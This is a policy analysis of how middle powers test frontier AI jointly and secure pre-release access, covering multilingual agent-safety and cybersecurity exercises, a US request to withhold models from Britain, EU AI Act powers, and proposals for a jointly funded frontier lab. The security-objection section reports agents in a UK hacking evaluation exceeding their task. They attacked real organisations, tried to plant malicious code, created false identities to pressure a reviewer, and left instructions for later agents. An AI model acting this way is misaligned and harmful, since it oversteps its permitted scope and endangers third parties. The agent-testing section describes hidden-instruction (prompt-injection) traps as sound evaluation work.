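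Singapore's strand tested two agents, a larger one with closed weights (Model A) and a smaller one with open weights (Model B). Each agent received 156 tasks in each of nine languages: English, Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu. The agents could use simulated tools, such as email or a bank account. Two AI judges and human reviewers then assessed the full record of what the agent did on each task, about 2,800 records in all.

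The tasks set three kinds of trap:

- A user asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. The agent passed only if it refused.
- A user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. The agent passed if the attack did not work, but failed if it refused the harmless task as well.
- A user asked for something harmless but vague or risky, such as posting a list of messages, one of which contained a password. The agent passed if it left out the password or asked what to do.

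Model A passed about 33% to 57% of the tasks, depending on the language, with a mean of about 46%. Model B passed about 14% to 35%, with a mean of about 23%. Seah and colleagues think these low pass rates may be a sign that agents have greater safety problems than chatbots, but warn that the models and tasks differed from those in the multilingual exercise.

An agent could fail a task by carrying it out badly as well as by doing harm, so the figures do not mean that Model A did harm in more than half of its tasks. In English, about 30% of the harmless tasks ended in an execution failure, sometimes because a simulated tool did not behave like the real one. Low ability could also make an agent look safer. Canada's team found that both agents resisted hidden instructions better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following instructions in Farsi. The team expects the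 agents to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable.

Small differences in pass rate between languages are weak evidence of real differences. If the 156 tasks were a random sample, a pass rate near 50% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus eight percentage points. Singapore's strand also ran each task only once per agent and language, even though an agent may refuse a request on one attempt and comply on the next. The English baseline is a little uncertain too, since Model A's overall pass rate is 57.1% in the Canadian team's analysis and 60% in the French team's.

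The results on AI judges are probably more useful. One judge disagreed with the human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The judges were usually too lenient. For example, they classified a task that involved moving money out of stolen accounts as harmless. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had begun a harmful task but still recorded the agent's response as an outright refusal. In Mandarin, however, both judges were stricter than the human reviewers.

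With error rates like these, a Korean or Japanese ministry could not rely on a test report that only an AI judge had scored. It would need fluent reviewers who understand AI agents, and few institutes have them in more than two or three languages. The strongest practical case for joint testing is that members can share these reviewers, who are slow to train and hard to hire.

### The cybersecurity strand

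In the cybersecurity strand, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open-weight models on 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each. They divided the work, each changing different settings to see which affected the score. The results depended far more on the choice of puzzles than on the settings. In one set of baseline runs, the better model (Model E) solved 67.5% of the easier puzzles and 10.5% of the harder ones. Doubling the limit on how much text it could read and write, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (fragments of words), made almost no difference.

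Faulty test environments mattered more. On the easier puzzles, searches of the records found signs of technical trouble, such as a missing file or a timeout, in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of the other model's. In one puzzle, the instructions gave a file the wrong name, which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. A government that saw only the final scores would have underestimated what the models could do, which in cybersecurity is more dangerous than overestimating it.

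Seah and colleagues state that their main purpose was to study how to test agents, not to produce scores. The models they tested are also old, since the exercise took place eleven months before the release of Fable 5. The Network had published no later exercise by October 2026. Middle powers have shown that they can organise a demanding test without the United States, although the harder puzzles ran on code from the American institute. They have not yet published a joint result that would help a ministry choose between the models on sale today.

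### Who designs the tests and who runs them

An institute can take part in a joint exercise without being able to do the work alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record what each member did. It distinguishes design authority, the power to decide what to test and how to score it, from infrastructure authority, which is control over what the test needs to run, including computing power, data, money and access to the model.

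Authority over a test's design has two levels, so one institute may write some of the tasks or choose the languages while another sets the overall rules, such as what counts as harm and which judge to use. For the agent exercise, Kenya's institute wrote ten tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, based on risks in its region. Singapore ran the tasks on its own platform and scored the results by its own method.

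| Institute | Exercises with a recorded role | Led | Ran models | Led or added new parts to the design |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| UK | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Japan | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| United States | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Australia | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| France | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| South Korea | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| EU AI Office | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Kenya | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

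The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Canada and Kenya have no documented model runs in any of the three exercises. Canada translated prompts, reviewed answers in Cantonese and Farsi, and helped to analyse the cybersecurity records. National income does not explain which institutes ran the models, because Canada is far richer than Kenya but was in much the same position.

Adan and colleagues acknowledge limits to what the records can prove. Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have chosen to specialise, and a report may describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's. Canada might reasonably have decided that its linguists would be more useful to the group than another run of the same tests.

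In the agent exercise, the AI judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. India is not a member and Kenya did not control the scoring, so the people best placed to notice the errors had the least power to correct them. It is doubtful that this division of authority caused the errors, and Adan and colleagues do not claim that it did. In the multilingual exercise, the judge did worst in Japanese, although Japan helped lead the exercise. A shortage of training data or a poor choice of judge could explain the results equally well.

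The distinction matters most when a small member needs a test that the group has not planned. Suppose Canada wants to know whether a new agent leaks health records when patients write in Quebec French. It can write the tasks and find the reviewers, but if it cannot run the agent itself, it must wait for Singapore or the UK to schedule the test, and ask again whenever the developer updates the model. Such a member has gained better methods and some influence over what the group does, but it still depends on others, though now on friendlier ones.

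Adan and colleagues propose conditions that would reduce this dependence. Each participant would lead at least one family of tasks, including the scoring, and would receive computing power and model access directly. Written terms would last several years. Evaluators would check AI judges separately in every language, and participants could publish on their own and keep using the tests they helped build. According to the public record, Kenya's role in the agent exercise did not fully meet any of these conditions.

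Testing models that are already on sale need not be expensive. In the African projects that Adan and colleagues studied, a Ugandan team studied speech recognition with about 20 hours on high-end processors, and a South African team used university machines and rented cloud services. Tests of advanced agents would cost more, but a government such as Canada's could certainly pay for them. Money helps less before a model's release, because an institute cannot test the model unless the developer gives it access.

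## Who gets to test the models, and who can act on the results

Testing protects the public only if a government can do three things: get a model before release, test it in depth, and stop the sale or attach conditions to it if the results are bad. Early access lets the government prepare for what the model can do. Testing in depth usually requires things that ordinary customers do not get, such as a version with the safety filters switched off. None of the six middle powers appears to have a legal right to do all three.

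| Body | Getting a model before release | Testing it in depth | Stopping or conditioning its sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | With the developer's consent | With the developer's consent | No power |
| US government | Voluntary agreements with developers | Voluntary agreements with developers | Export controls, as with Fable 5 |
| EU AI Office | No right to demand it | Legal right for models on the EU market | Legal right for models on the EU market |

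### Testing by consent

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to inform policy and supply technical tools for regulation, according to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*. It did not make the institute a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel a company to share a model, and that changing this would take legislation.

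Voluntary agreements nevertheless gave the institute considerable access. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year the two institutes tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*. Developers have also let the British testers switch off the filters that block hacking requests. With the filters on, testers can learn how well they work, but not what the model could do for someone who got past them.

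Developers also benefit from the arrangement. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and companies would rather learn about these in private. But a company can stop cooperating at any time, and in September 2026 the US government gave two companies a reason to stop.

### The American request of September 2026

The US government spent the summer building its own system for reviewing models. In May it announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it had with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By July, CNBC's sources said, companies needed the government's approval for their lists of partners who would get early access to their most capable models. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*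 reports that the White House called participation voluntary, but the sources disputed this. In August the White House finished a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. The review covered only closed models, and it was unclear how the government would enforce it, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026).

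The first sign of trouble for Britain came on 9 September, after Anthropic had declined to give the institute its latest model, Mythos 5.1, which the company had released only to a set of American organisations. The refusal raised fears in the UK that reviewing frontier AI would become "the sole province of Washington", in the words of Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026).

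On 24 September Politico reported the probable reason. The Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute until American agencies had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reported that the White House wanted to be sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. A senior US official also justified the request to Politico on the grounds that "they're American companies."

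Anthropic seems to have complied. When it announced Mythos 5.1, it said it was working with the US government to reach more domestic and international partners as quickly as possible. On 22 September it also launched Claude Opus 5.5. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, counts this as the second model in a month that Anthropic did not submit to the institute.

OpenAI's response is less clear. The company launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on the same day as Opus 5.5 and declined to comment on the request. On 28 September the institute published a test of another OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra. The institute may have received that model before the request or tested it after release, so the test does not prove that OpenAI ignored the White House.

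The British government did not retaliate. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Anthropic's model, and the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, lobbied privately. On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had reversed its position, so American developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. The administration and both companies did not immediately answer Reuters' questions about the report (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) lists Google DeepMind, along with Anthropic and OpenAI, among the companies whose models the institute could see again.

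In mid-November, Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described access as restored. They put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. It lasted longer for Anthropic's models, since the company's first refusal was public more than a month before the reversal. Britain's legal position has not changed. Narayan's planned amendments to a cybersecurity bill would reportedly require operators of critical infrastructure to disclose AI-related breaches, but would not oblige developers to submit models for testing.

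### What the request means for shared testing

The American wish to test first is reasonable. A model that finds software flaws is dangerous to anyone who has not yet fixed them, and any government would want to protect its own systems. But the order of testing can determine whether a second tester gets early access at all. If American agencies finish their review on a Monday and the developer releases the model on Tuesday, the British institute receives it at about the same time as everyone else, including attackers, even though nobody has formally refused it early access.

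Delay does less damage if the developer limits the model to a small group, because most attackers don't have it either. So Opus 5.5 and the two GPT-6 models were probably a more serious loss for Britain than Mythos 5.1, even though Mythos is better known for hacking.

Most reports describe the American message as a request, not an order. Anthropic had good reason to treat it as more than a request, because an export control had taken two of its models off the market three months earlier. A supplier state that can block sales seldom has to do so to get its way. Foreign governments can therefore achieve only so much by negotiating with the developer alone, since the developer can keep its promise only while its own government doesn't object.

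When institutes divide up testing, one institute's loss of access can affect the others too. If Canada, Japan and Australia relied on the UK to test unreleased models for hacking ability, the US government could leave all four countries without results by telling two companies to withhold their models. Having several institutes run the tests would not help if they all needed the same American permission. The Network's joint exercises avoided this problem because they mostly used open-weight models that were already available.

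The end of the dispute slightly weakens the case for joint action, because it suggests that a middle power can sometimes solve such a problem alone. In June Britain asked by itself for an exemption from the order against Fable 5 and failed, but in October its lobbying seems to have worked. But few others could count on the same result. Bloomberg describes the British institute as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, so Washington and the developers lose more by excluding it than by excluding a smaller one.

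### The EU's power to evaluate models

The EU is the only one of the six that does not rely entirely on developers' goodwill. Its AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. These developers must test their models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises them, and its enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

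An investigation would normally begin with a demand for documents. If the documents do not show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The developer must provide access through its programming interface or other technical means, which may include source code. The Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

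A developer that refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual sales of €40 billion, the maximum would be €1.2 billion. The threat of a fine gives developers a real incentive to cooperate, and the British institute has no comparable power.

The EU lacks the earliest of the three powers. The AI Office cannot demand an unreleased model, because the Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice promise to send the Office a safety report around the time of release, which gives it the developer's findings but not the model. A company can also avoid the Act by not selling in Europe. If Mythos 5.1 had no European users in September, the Office probably had no more right to test it than the British institute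 did. Models that were on the market before August 2025 do not have to comply until August 2027.

The Office's enforcement powers are four months old and have little track record. Leicht, whose criticism Schwab and colleagues discuss, thinks enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. Trump's threats over digital taxes make that view plausible, since an order to withdraw an American model would be far more provocative than a tax. The Office might demand documents quite often but almost never order a model withdrawn. Even so, a developer has a reason to agree to a test voluntarily if it knows the Office can insist on one.

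### Many institutes, little authority

Other middle powers have written plenty of rules for AI, but few with legal force. Schwab and colleagues catalogued the provisions on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU, as they stood on 30 July 2026. They looked at risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had rules in at least three of these four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law. Outside the EU, no jurisdiction legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Governments had given almost none of their evaluation bodies the power to act on their findings.

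The 22% figure needs careful interpretation because it gives every provision the same weight, even though one enforceable article can matter more than a dozen guidelines. By this measure, a country with many strategy documents will look weaker than a country with only a single law. The finding about evaluation bodies is more troubling for a coalition, because joining institutes that can only observe gives them no authority beyond what each already has.

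The rules also tend to be enforceable only after harm occurs, as Schwab and colleagues point out, because prohibitions in the sample cover what someone does with a system nearly four times as often as what the system can do. They argue that governments can close many of these gaps at home without first agreeing internationally on which abilities to forbid.

A national law would help more when a company is reluctant to allow testing than when its home government is. Britain could forbid the sale of advanced models that its institute had not tested, but it could not make Anthropic hand over a model against American orders. The company would have to stay out of the British market until Washington relented. It would lose more sales if Japan, South Korea and Canada had passed the same law, which is a reason for the countries to agree on the text even if each parliament votes on it separately.

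### Ways to secure access

Governments could obtain some access without a new law by making it a condition of public contracts. An agency would buy a model only if the developer let a public institute test the version on offer, including its filters and connected tools, and test it again after major updates. The developer would probably agree, because the test would cost it little compared with the contract. In the earlier example of five governments buying from one developer, each contract earned the developer €120 million. If supporting a test cost €5 million, a single government's contract would be enough to persuade it. An agency that can refuse to buy a model after a bad result also has a limited form of the third power, since it can keep the model out of hospitals and ministries even if it cannot stop private sales.

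In a related proposal, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the British institute to help set requirements for testing AI in critical infrastructure, and the national accreditation service to certify private firms to do the work. This would relieve a shortage of public testers. It would not provide early access to models, because a contract covers only models that the developer is allowed to sell and the agency wants to buy. It also could not have secured Mythos 5.1 for Britain while Anthropic was following the American request.

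A wider group of countries might instead rely on the EU's powers. The AI Office can appoint outside experts, and the code of practice generally expects developers of the riskiest models to use independent evaluators. The British institute is well qualified for either role. The AI Act also lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators under a confidentiality agreement, so a Canadian or Japanese regulator could learn the results of tests it has no legal power to require.

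This route has limits. The British institute is not a regulator, so it might need one to receive the information on its behalf. The Office may evaluate a model only to check compliance with EU law or to investigate risks to the EU, so it could not evaluate one to answer a question that matters only to Canada. The partners would also depend on the EU's willingness to confront the United States. They would have little say in that decision, although they might also suffer any retaliation.

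Testing after release needs the least permission, since anyone can download an open-weight model. The British and American institutes jointly tested one, the Chinese model Kimi K3, in July 2026. The British institute has found that two other Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, are about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Such tests show a government what attackers will soon be able to do with models that nobody can withdraw.

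A tester can buy ordinary access to a closed model, but it will face the same filters as other customers, and the developer can close its account. It also can't start until the model is released, so if a thorough test takes four weeks, customers and attackers will have had the model for a month by the time the results arrive. The delay matters less to a ministry that can wait for the results before buying than to a cybersecurity agency that has to defend against the model from its first day on sale. Middle powers should probably treat testing after release as what they can always rely on, and early access as a valuable addition they may lose.

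The remaining approach is to make the tests so useful that developers and the US government want them. Britain's AI Security Institute already works this way. Its researchers have found attacks that defeat leading safeguards, it has partnerships with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and its testing software, Inspect, has users in the United States. State testers can also draw on national security expertise that private evaluators lack, as the institute has argued.

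Britain's expertise helps to explain why it had access in the first place and may have helped to restore it, but did not prevent the interruption. Granting access on the basis of expertise also favours institutes that are already strong, because testers get better by working on the newest models. Smaller members would have to offer something scarce, such as the reviewers in nine languages who took part in the Network's exercise on agents. Developers sell their models worldwide, so they also need fluent speakers to check AI judges.

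### The security objection

Each additional tester increases the risk that something will go wrong. A leak could reveal how to get past a model's safeguards, and a test of dangerous abilities can itself become dangerous. An incident at Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, described in its *Incident Report* (2026), is one example.

The institute was comparing two simulated computer networks used to test hacking skills. It ran seven models on them 122 times in total. The models had access to the open internet, and the developers' hacking filters were switched off. In 10 of the runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created false identities to pressure the reviewer, who refused to approve the code. The institute noticed unusual traffic on 28 July and stopped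 the tests within about an hour. It has found no resulting harm, though it admits that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided.

Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible in nine of the ten runs, so it went beyond its task in about a fifth of its 43 runs. That is not a reliable estimate of how often it would do so elsewhere, because one agent left instructions online that later agents found and used, and faulty prompts had led some agents to believe that they could not solve the task by legitimate means.

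The institute accepted part of the blame. It had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough as models improved. It also had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran. It paused its riskiest hacking tests and, before resuming them, tightened limits on internet access, introduced real-time monitoring, and reviewed how it designs tests and the environments they run in. By 1 October it could restart most of its work, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

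The pause overlapped with the American request, but US officials did not mention the incident among the reasons they gave Politico. The incident would also be a weak argument for leaving testing to Americans. OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed similar incidents in their own tests, and both kept working with outside evaluators after this one, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's former chief scientist, has said the companies themselves could not stop a hostile state from stealing their models.

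The objection applies more strongly to giving every coalition member the same access. The British institute is unusually well funded and still took about three days to notice the problem. A smaller institute might take longer, and an accident there could lead developers to withdraw access from the whole group. It would be safer to run the most dangerous tests at two or three well-protected sites and let staff from other members work there. Those members would need a written right to propose tests and see the full records, or they would be as dependent on the host as they were in the Network's exercises.

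## Joint investment in a frontier model: cost, design and doubts

The most ambitious form of pooling open to middle powers is a jointly owned developer able to match the best American models. The governments that owned it could test its models as early as they liked, and no foreign official could switch those models off. A "fast follower" would cost less because it stays some months behind the frontier and imitates what has already worked. Chinese companies and France's Mistral have tried this with varying success. People who call for "European frontier AI" may mean either project, although a frontier developer can cost at least ten times as much as a fast follower.

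### Leicht's $500 billion plan

Leicht wrote *The Moonshot* within days of the order against Fable 5 to work out what it would take to match the leading American AI developers. Leicht assumes that frontier models give their owners a decisive economic and military advantage, and that allies cannot count on access to American models. Leicht accepts that both assumptions are open to dispute, but the evidence for them seemed to be growing.

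The first members would be the EU, Canada and Australia. Europe would bring most of the money and industry, Canada would add researchers, and Canada and Australia could host data centres. Leicht would also invite the UK, Japan and South Korea, but doubts that they would reliably join while they need American security guarantees. Countries that joined later would pay more.

The members would set up a body run like a private company, because no other structure has produced a frontier model. It would absorb teams from companies such as Mistral and Cohere but would not build on either company, since Leicht thinks the best researchers regard them as failed players. Each government would appoint a "czar" of roughly ministerial rank, whose staff would help the project and the government understand each other. They would stay out of the technical work so that officials could not slow it down. Treasuries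 would pay most of the early costs and own the resulting company, as with Airbus.

| Item | Cost over four years | What it pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and data centres | $275–300 billion | About 3 million processors of Nvidia's Blackwell class, drawing 5–6 gigawatts |
| Rented compute | $25 billion | Capacity to start work before the data centres open |
| Staff | $65 billion | Founders, about 150 senior researchers and 3,000 others |
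| Acquisitions | $25 billion | Roughly half of the members' existing AI sector |
| Energy | $13 billion | Electricity, grid improvements and new generation |
| Outside AI agents | $3 billion | Foreign coding agents for the first 18 months |
| Political compensation | $80 billion | Cheaper electricity, payments to host regions, and money for people whom the project harms |
| Total | $486–511 billion | |

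The items add up to Leicht's total of about $500 billion, but they are guesses. Leicht warns that the hardware figures could be well off, though probably not by a factor of ten. The staff estimate is the least reliable. Its parts add up to $62.5 billion, including $10 billion for senior researchers, who would cost less than half that at the stated $5–8 million a year each. The $40 billion for the 3,000 other staff works out at about $3.3 million per person per year. These errors hardly affect the conclusion, because owned and rented compute make up more than 60% of the budget. Even if the chips and data centres cost half as much as Leicht thinks, the project would still need around $350 billion.

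Spread over four years, the full sum is $125 billion a year, about a sixth of what Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together planned to invest in 2026. Leicht considers such comparisons misleading because those companies also need computing power to serve their customers.

The budget does not cover anything after the fourth year. Leicht hopes for a deployed frontier model about two years after launch, and expects the achievement to help "for about three months" before competitors move ahead. American developers pay for the next model partly out of sales, but this project would begin with government customers, and its members might have to push their own companies to use its models. Member governments should therefore expect to keep funding the project.

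Leicht says readers can take this as a plan or as a *reductio ad absurdum* showing that nobody will do it, and concludes that "In the real world, none of this will happen." The $500 billion is best read as a challenge to politicians who promise parity for much less. Leicht still prefers to negotiate access to American models and use them well. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, attacks a later Leicht essay for going further in that direction and tying European industry to American laboratories.

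### The Oxford Martin blueprint

Seven months earlier, *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry et al., 2025), an Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative memo by 29 people including Yoshua Bengio, had argued that a joint project could reach the frontier. It proposes that middle powers pool computing power, researchers and data. The partnership would have a few core sites rather than one for each member, and its managers could run it without waiting for every government to agree. Members could contribute money, machines, data or people, and might receive access to the models in proportion to their contributions.

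The memo estimates costs by extrapolating past trends. The leading training run of 2025 cost about $480 million, and such costs have grown by a factor of 2.4 a year, so a leading run would cost $6.6 billion in 2028. A leading computing cluster cost $3 billion in 2025 and would cost $20.6 billion in 2028 if its cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year. These sums exceed most national AI budgets but are manageable for a group of countries.

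The economic case for sharing training costs is that they stay the same however many people use the model. *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site that summarises the memo, compares training to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. Countries can split the cost of writing the book and then each print their own copies.

The memo's best-known figure is that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. Abecassis and colleagues took the 100 most-cited people listed under "machine learning" on Google Scholar and counted anyone who met either condition. An Indian or Russian researcher who has spent twenty years in California therefore counts, even though India and Russia may not be in the partnership. Citations also build up over a career, so the list favours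 eminent academics over the younger engineers who know how to run a very large training job. The figure shows that many leading researchers have ties to countries other than the United States and China, but it is poor evidence of how many would move.

### Training one model in several countries

Pooling computing power would be politically easier if each country kept its own machines. In federated training, each national centre trains a copy of the model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes. The centres merge these changes before the next round. A hospital's records could improve the common model without leaving the country, but this does not guarantee privacy, because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data.

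Distance makes the method slower. For a model with a trillion parameters, each stored as two bytes, sending a full set of changes over a link of 100 gigabits per second takes 160 seconds. If a training step takes 10 seconds and the centres merge after every step, the processors are idle 94% of the time. Merging after every 500 steps cuts the idle time to about 3%, but the copies diverge between merges and the merged model may be worse. Abecassis and colleagues accept that concentrated computing power will keep some advantage.

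There is little evidence that federated training works at the frontier. The OECD.AI essay cites a federated learning collaboration between France's supercomputing agency, GENCI, and the University of Bristol, but that is a research programme and has not produced a frontier model. It also cites the Trillion Parameter Consortium, in which supercomputing centres collaborate on large scientific models. Some of those centres are American, so the consortium is not evidence of what middle powers could manage without the United States. For now, federated training looks more useful for adding sensitive national data to a finished model than for building one from scratch.

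### Why the estimates differ

Other proposals fall between and below these figures. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank, wants a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory, with one site for researchers and up to five for computing. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovation, is instead running a competition. It planned to fund ten teams for two years from July 2026 and pick up to three winners in autumn 2028, each ready to raise €1 billion.

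| Proposal | Cost | What the money covers |
|---|---|---|
| Leicht | $500 billion over four years | Parity with a major American laboratory, including staff and political costs |
| Abecassis and colleagues | $6.6 billion and $20.6 billion in 2028 | One training run and one cluster, without staff |
| CFG | €30–35 billion over three years | Setting up a central research organisation |
| SPRIND | €125 million, then €1 billion per winner | Up to three new companies |

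Much of the gap between Leicht's estimate and the memo's comes from which costs each includes. Abecassis and colleagues say that their figures are not annual budgets and that a leading laboratory may undertake several such projects a year. Leicht adds the experiments before a successful training run, the computing power for AI agents that write the laboratory's code, and the increasingly expensive training after the main run.

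They also disagree about how far ingenuity can replace money. The memo cites DeepSeek and Mistral, which came fairly close to the frontier while spending less, and suggests that a partnership could focus on reliability and new methods. Leicht replies that the low costs quoted for Chinese models cover only the final training run, and that if a better method exists, a lab with more computing power will probably find it first.

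The memo proposed using machines that Europe was already planning, including five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. Even if finished on time, these would have provided only about a sixth of the chips in Leicht's plan. They will be late, since the EU opened bidding only on 30 July 2026, with about €1 billion committed, according to Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*.

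Trends may be a poor guide to future costs. According to the memo's notes, Anthropic's chief executive expected training runs to cost $5–10 billion by 2026, several times the memo's own figure of $1.1 billion for that year. Leicht's total is probably more realistic for a project intended to keep up with the leaders, while the memo's figures are closer to the price of one good model.

### The laboratory Europe has launched

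European governments have chosen a far smaller project. On 2 December 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) with the European Commission. Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026) describes a non-profit research laboratory with more than €1 billion in initial funding. Private partners, including the American chip designer AMD, have promised €800 million of this over five years. The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours of processor time a year.

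That is equivalent to about 11,400 processors running constantly, while Leicht's plan has about 260 times as many. The laboratory should open in the second quarter of 2027, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. France, Germany and the Commission had earlier planned to launch a non-profit "Frontier AI Initiative" in early 2026.

EFAI's budget is too small for it to aim at parity, and its founders do not describe that as its goal. They want it to look "beyond large language models" for ideas that are too slow for venture capital and too expensive for universities. That seems a reasonable research bet, and it at least avoids dividing the money by country. Europe has 35 national language models, none of them competitive, according to Kostanic's *Europe Has 35 National LLMs and None Are Competitive* (2026). But EFAI will not protect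 anyone from a cut-off in the next few years.

### Would the United States sell the chips?

Both serious plans for parity rely on American hardware. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge this in their notes and assume that access will continue. Leicht expects buying the chips to be harder than building the data centres, because a government willing to withhold a finished model from its allies may also withhold the chips needed to build a rival.

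The number of chips Leicht's plan needs would attract attention. Under the export rule that the Commerce Department drafted and withdrew in March 2026, special conditions could have applied to a country whose companies wanted 200,000 chips, and the plan needs fifteen times that number.

There are reasons to expect the United States to allow chip sales at first. Nvidia wants a wide range of customers and has influence in Washington. Chips are also less obviously dangerous than a model that finds software flaws, so officials would see the project as a threat only if they believed it could succeed, and Leicht suspects that many would doubt it could. But this protection weakens as the project improves. American officials may even find it easier to refuse allies than China, because they worry that cutting off Chinese buyers will speed up China's own chip industry.

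Leicht's answer is the "coercion shield", the threat to withhold chipmaking supplies in return. The founding coalition's threat would be weak, because it would have Europe's lithography machines but not South Korea's memory chips or Japan's materials. Buying chips early is a more dependable defence. A chip in a Finnish data centre keeps working after an export ban, unlike a model hosted in Virginia. If sales stopped halfway, the project would still have about 1.5 million processors and could keep training, but it would fall behind.

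The project would also depend on American companies for coding agents. Agents already do much of the coding inside leading laboratories, and the project would have to rent them from its competitors until it had good ones of its own. Anthropic already restricts the use of its most advanced models for developing frontier models, according to Leicht.

### Would researchers come?

Leicht's recruitment plan focuses mainly on former employees of the American laboratories. They would bring skills and a working knowledge of techniques that their old employers never published, which could save the project years of rediscovery. Leicht calls this "somewhat legal industrial espionage". The opportunity may not last, because laboratories are restricting how much each employee knows about the rest of the work, and fewer people learn the whole method when AI agents do more of it.

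The project could match American salaries but could not offer valuable shares, so it would have to pay more in cash. The seven or so founders might each need hundreds of millions of dollars. Abecassis and colleagues put more weight on purpose. They think many researchers would like to work for an accountable public project with serious resources, and some surely would. A few respected leaders could draw in many others, so both plans sensibly start with them.

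Money and chips do not guarantee the right team, however. According to the memo, Meta failed to reach the frontier partly because it had too few leading researchers, although it had plenty of computing power and data. A public project would also have to convince voters, many of whom fear for their own jobs, that pay packages of several million a year are justified.

### Could a late entrant catch up?

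An entrant has to plan for where the frontier will be when it arrives. If costs grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, as in the memo, a budget that matches the leaders' today would cover about a sixth of what is needed in two years. CFG's *Frontier AI initiative* estimates that development costs grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, in which case the same budget would cover about a twelfth. An EU envoy said Europe had 12 to 18 months to catch up, according to Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026). On that timetable, EFAI would open with five to fourteen months left.

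As AI does more of the research, entry becomes even harder. Suppose the leaders' private agents double the speed of their research, while the weaker agents available to the project make its research 50% faster. In a year, the leaders would do work that used to take 24 months, and the project would do work that used to take 18. The project would fall another six months behind, despite working faster than any laboratory did without such agents.

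xAI is the most useful recent case, and it can support either side. The company was founded only in 2023, yet the memo uses its Grok 4 as the benchmark for the most expensive training run of 2025. A late entrant with enough money and chips could evidently get close. By June 2026, though, xAI was renting computing power to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. Leicht takes this as a sign that even companies near the frontier see little profit in second place.

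Automation might make a shortage of experienced staff less of a problem for a newcomer. If agents can do most of the research, computing power matters more, and governments can buy it. But this helps only if someone will supply both the chips and a capable first generation of agents. Without them, parity within four years seems unlikely even at Leicht's price.

### What a follower is worth

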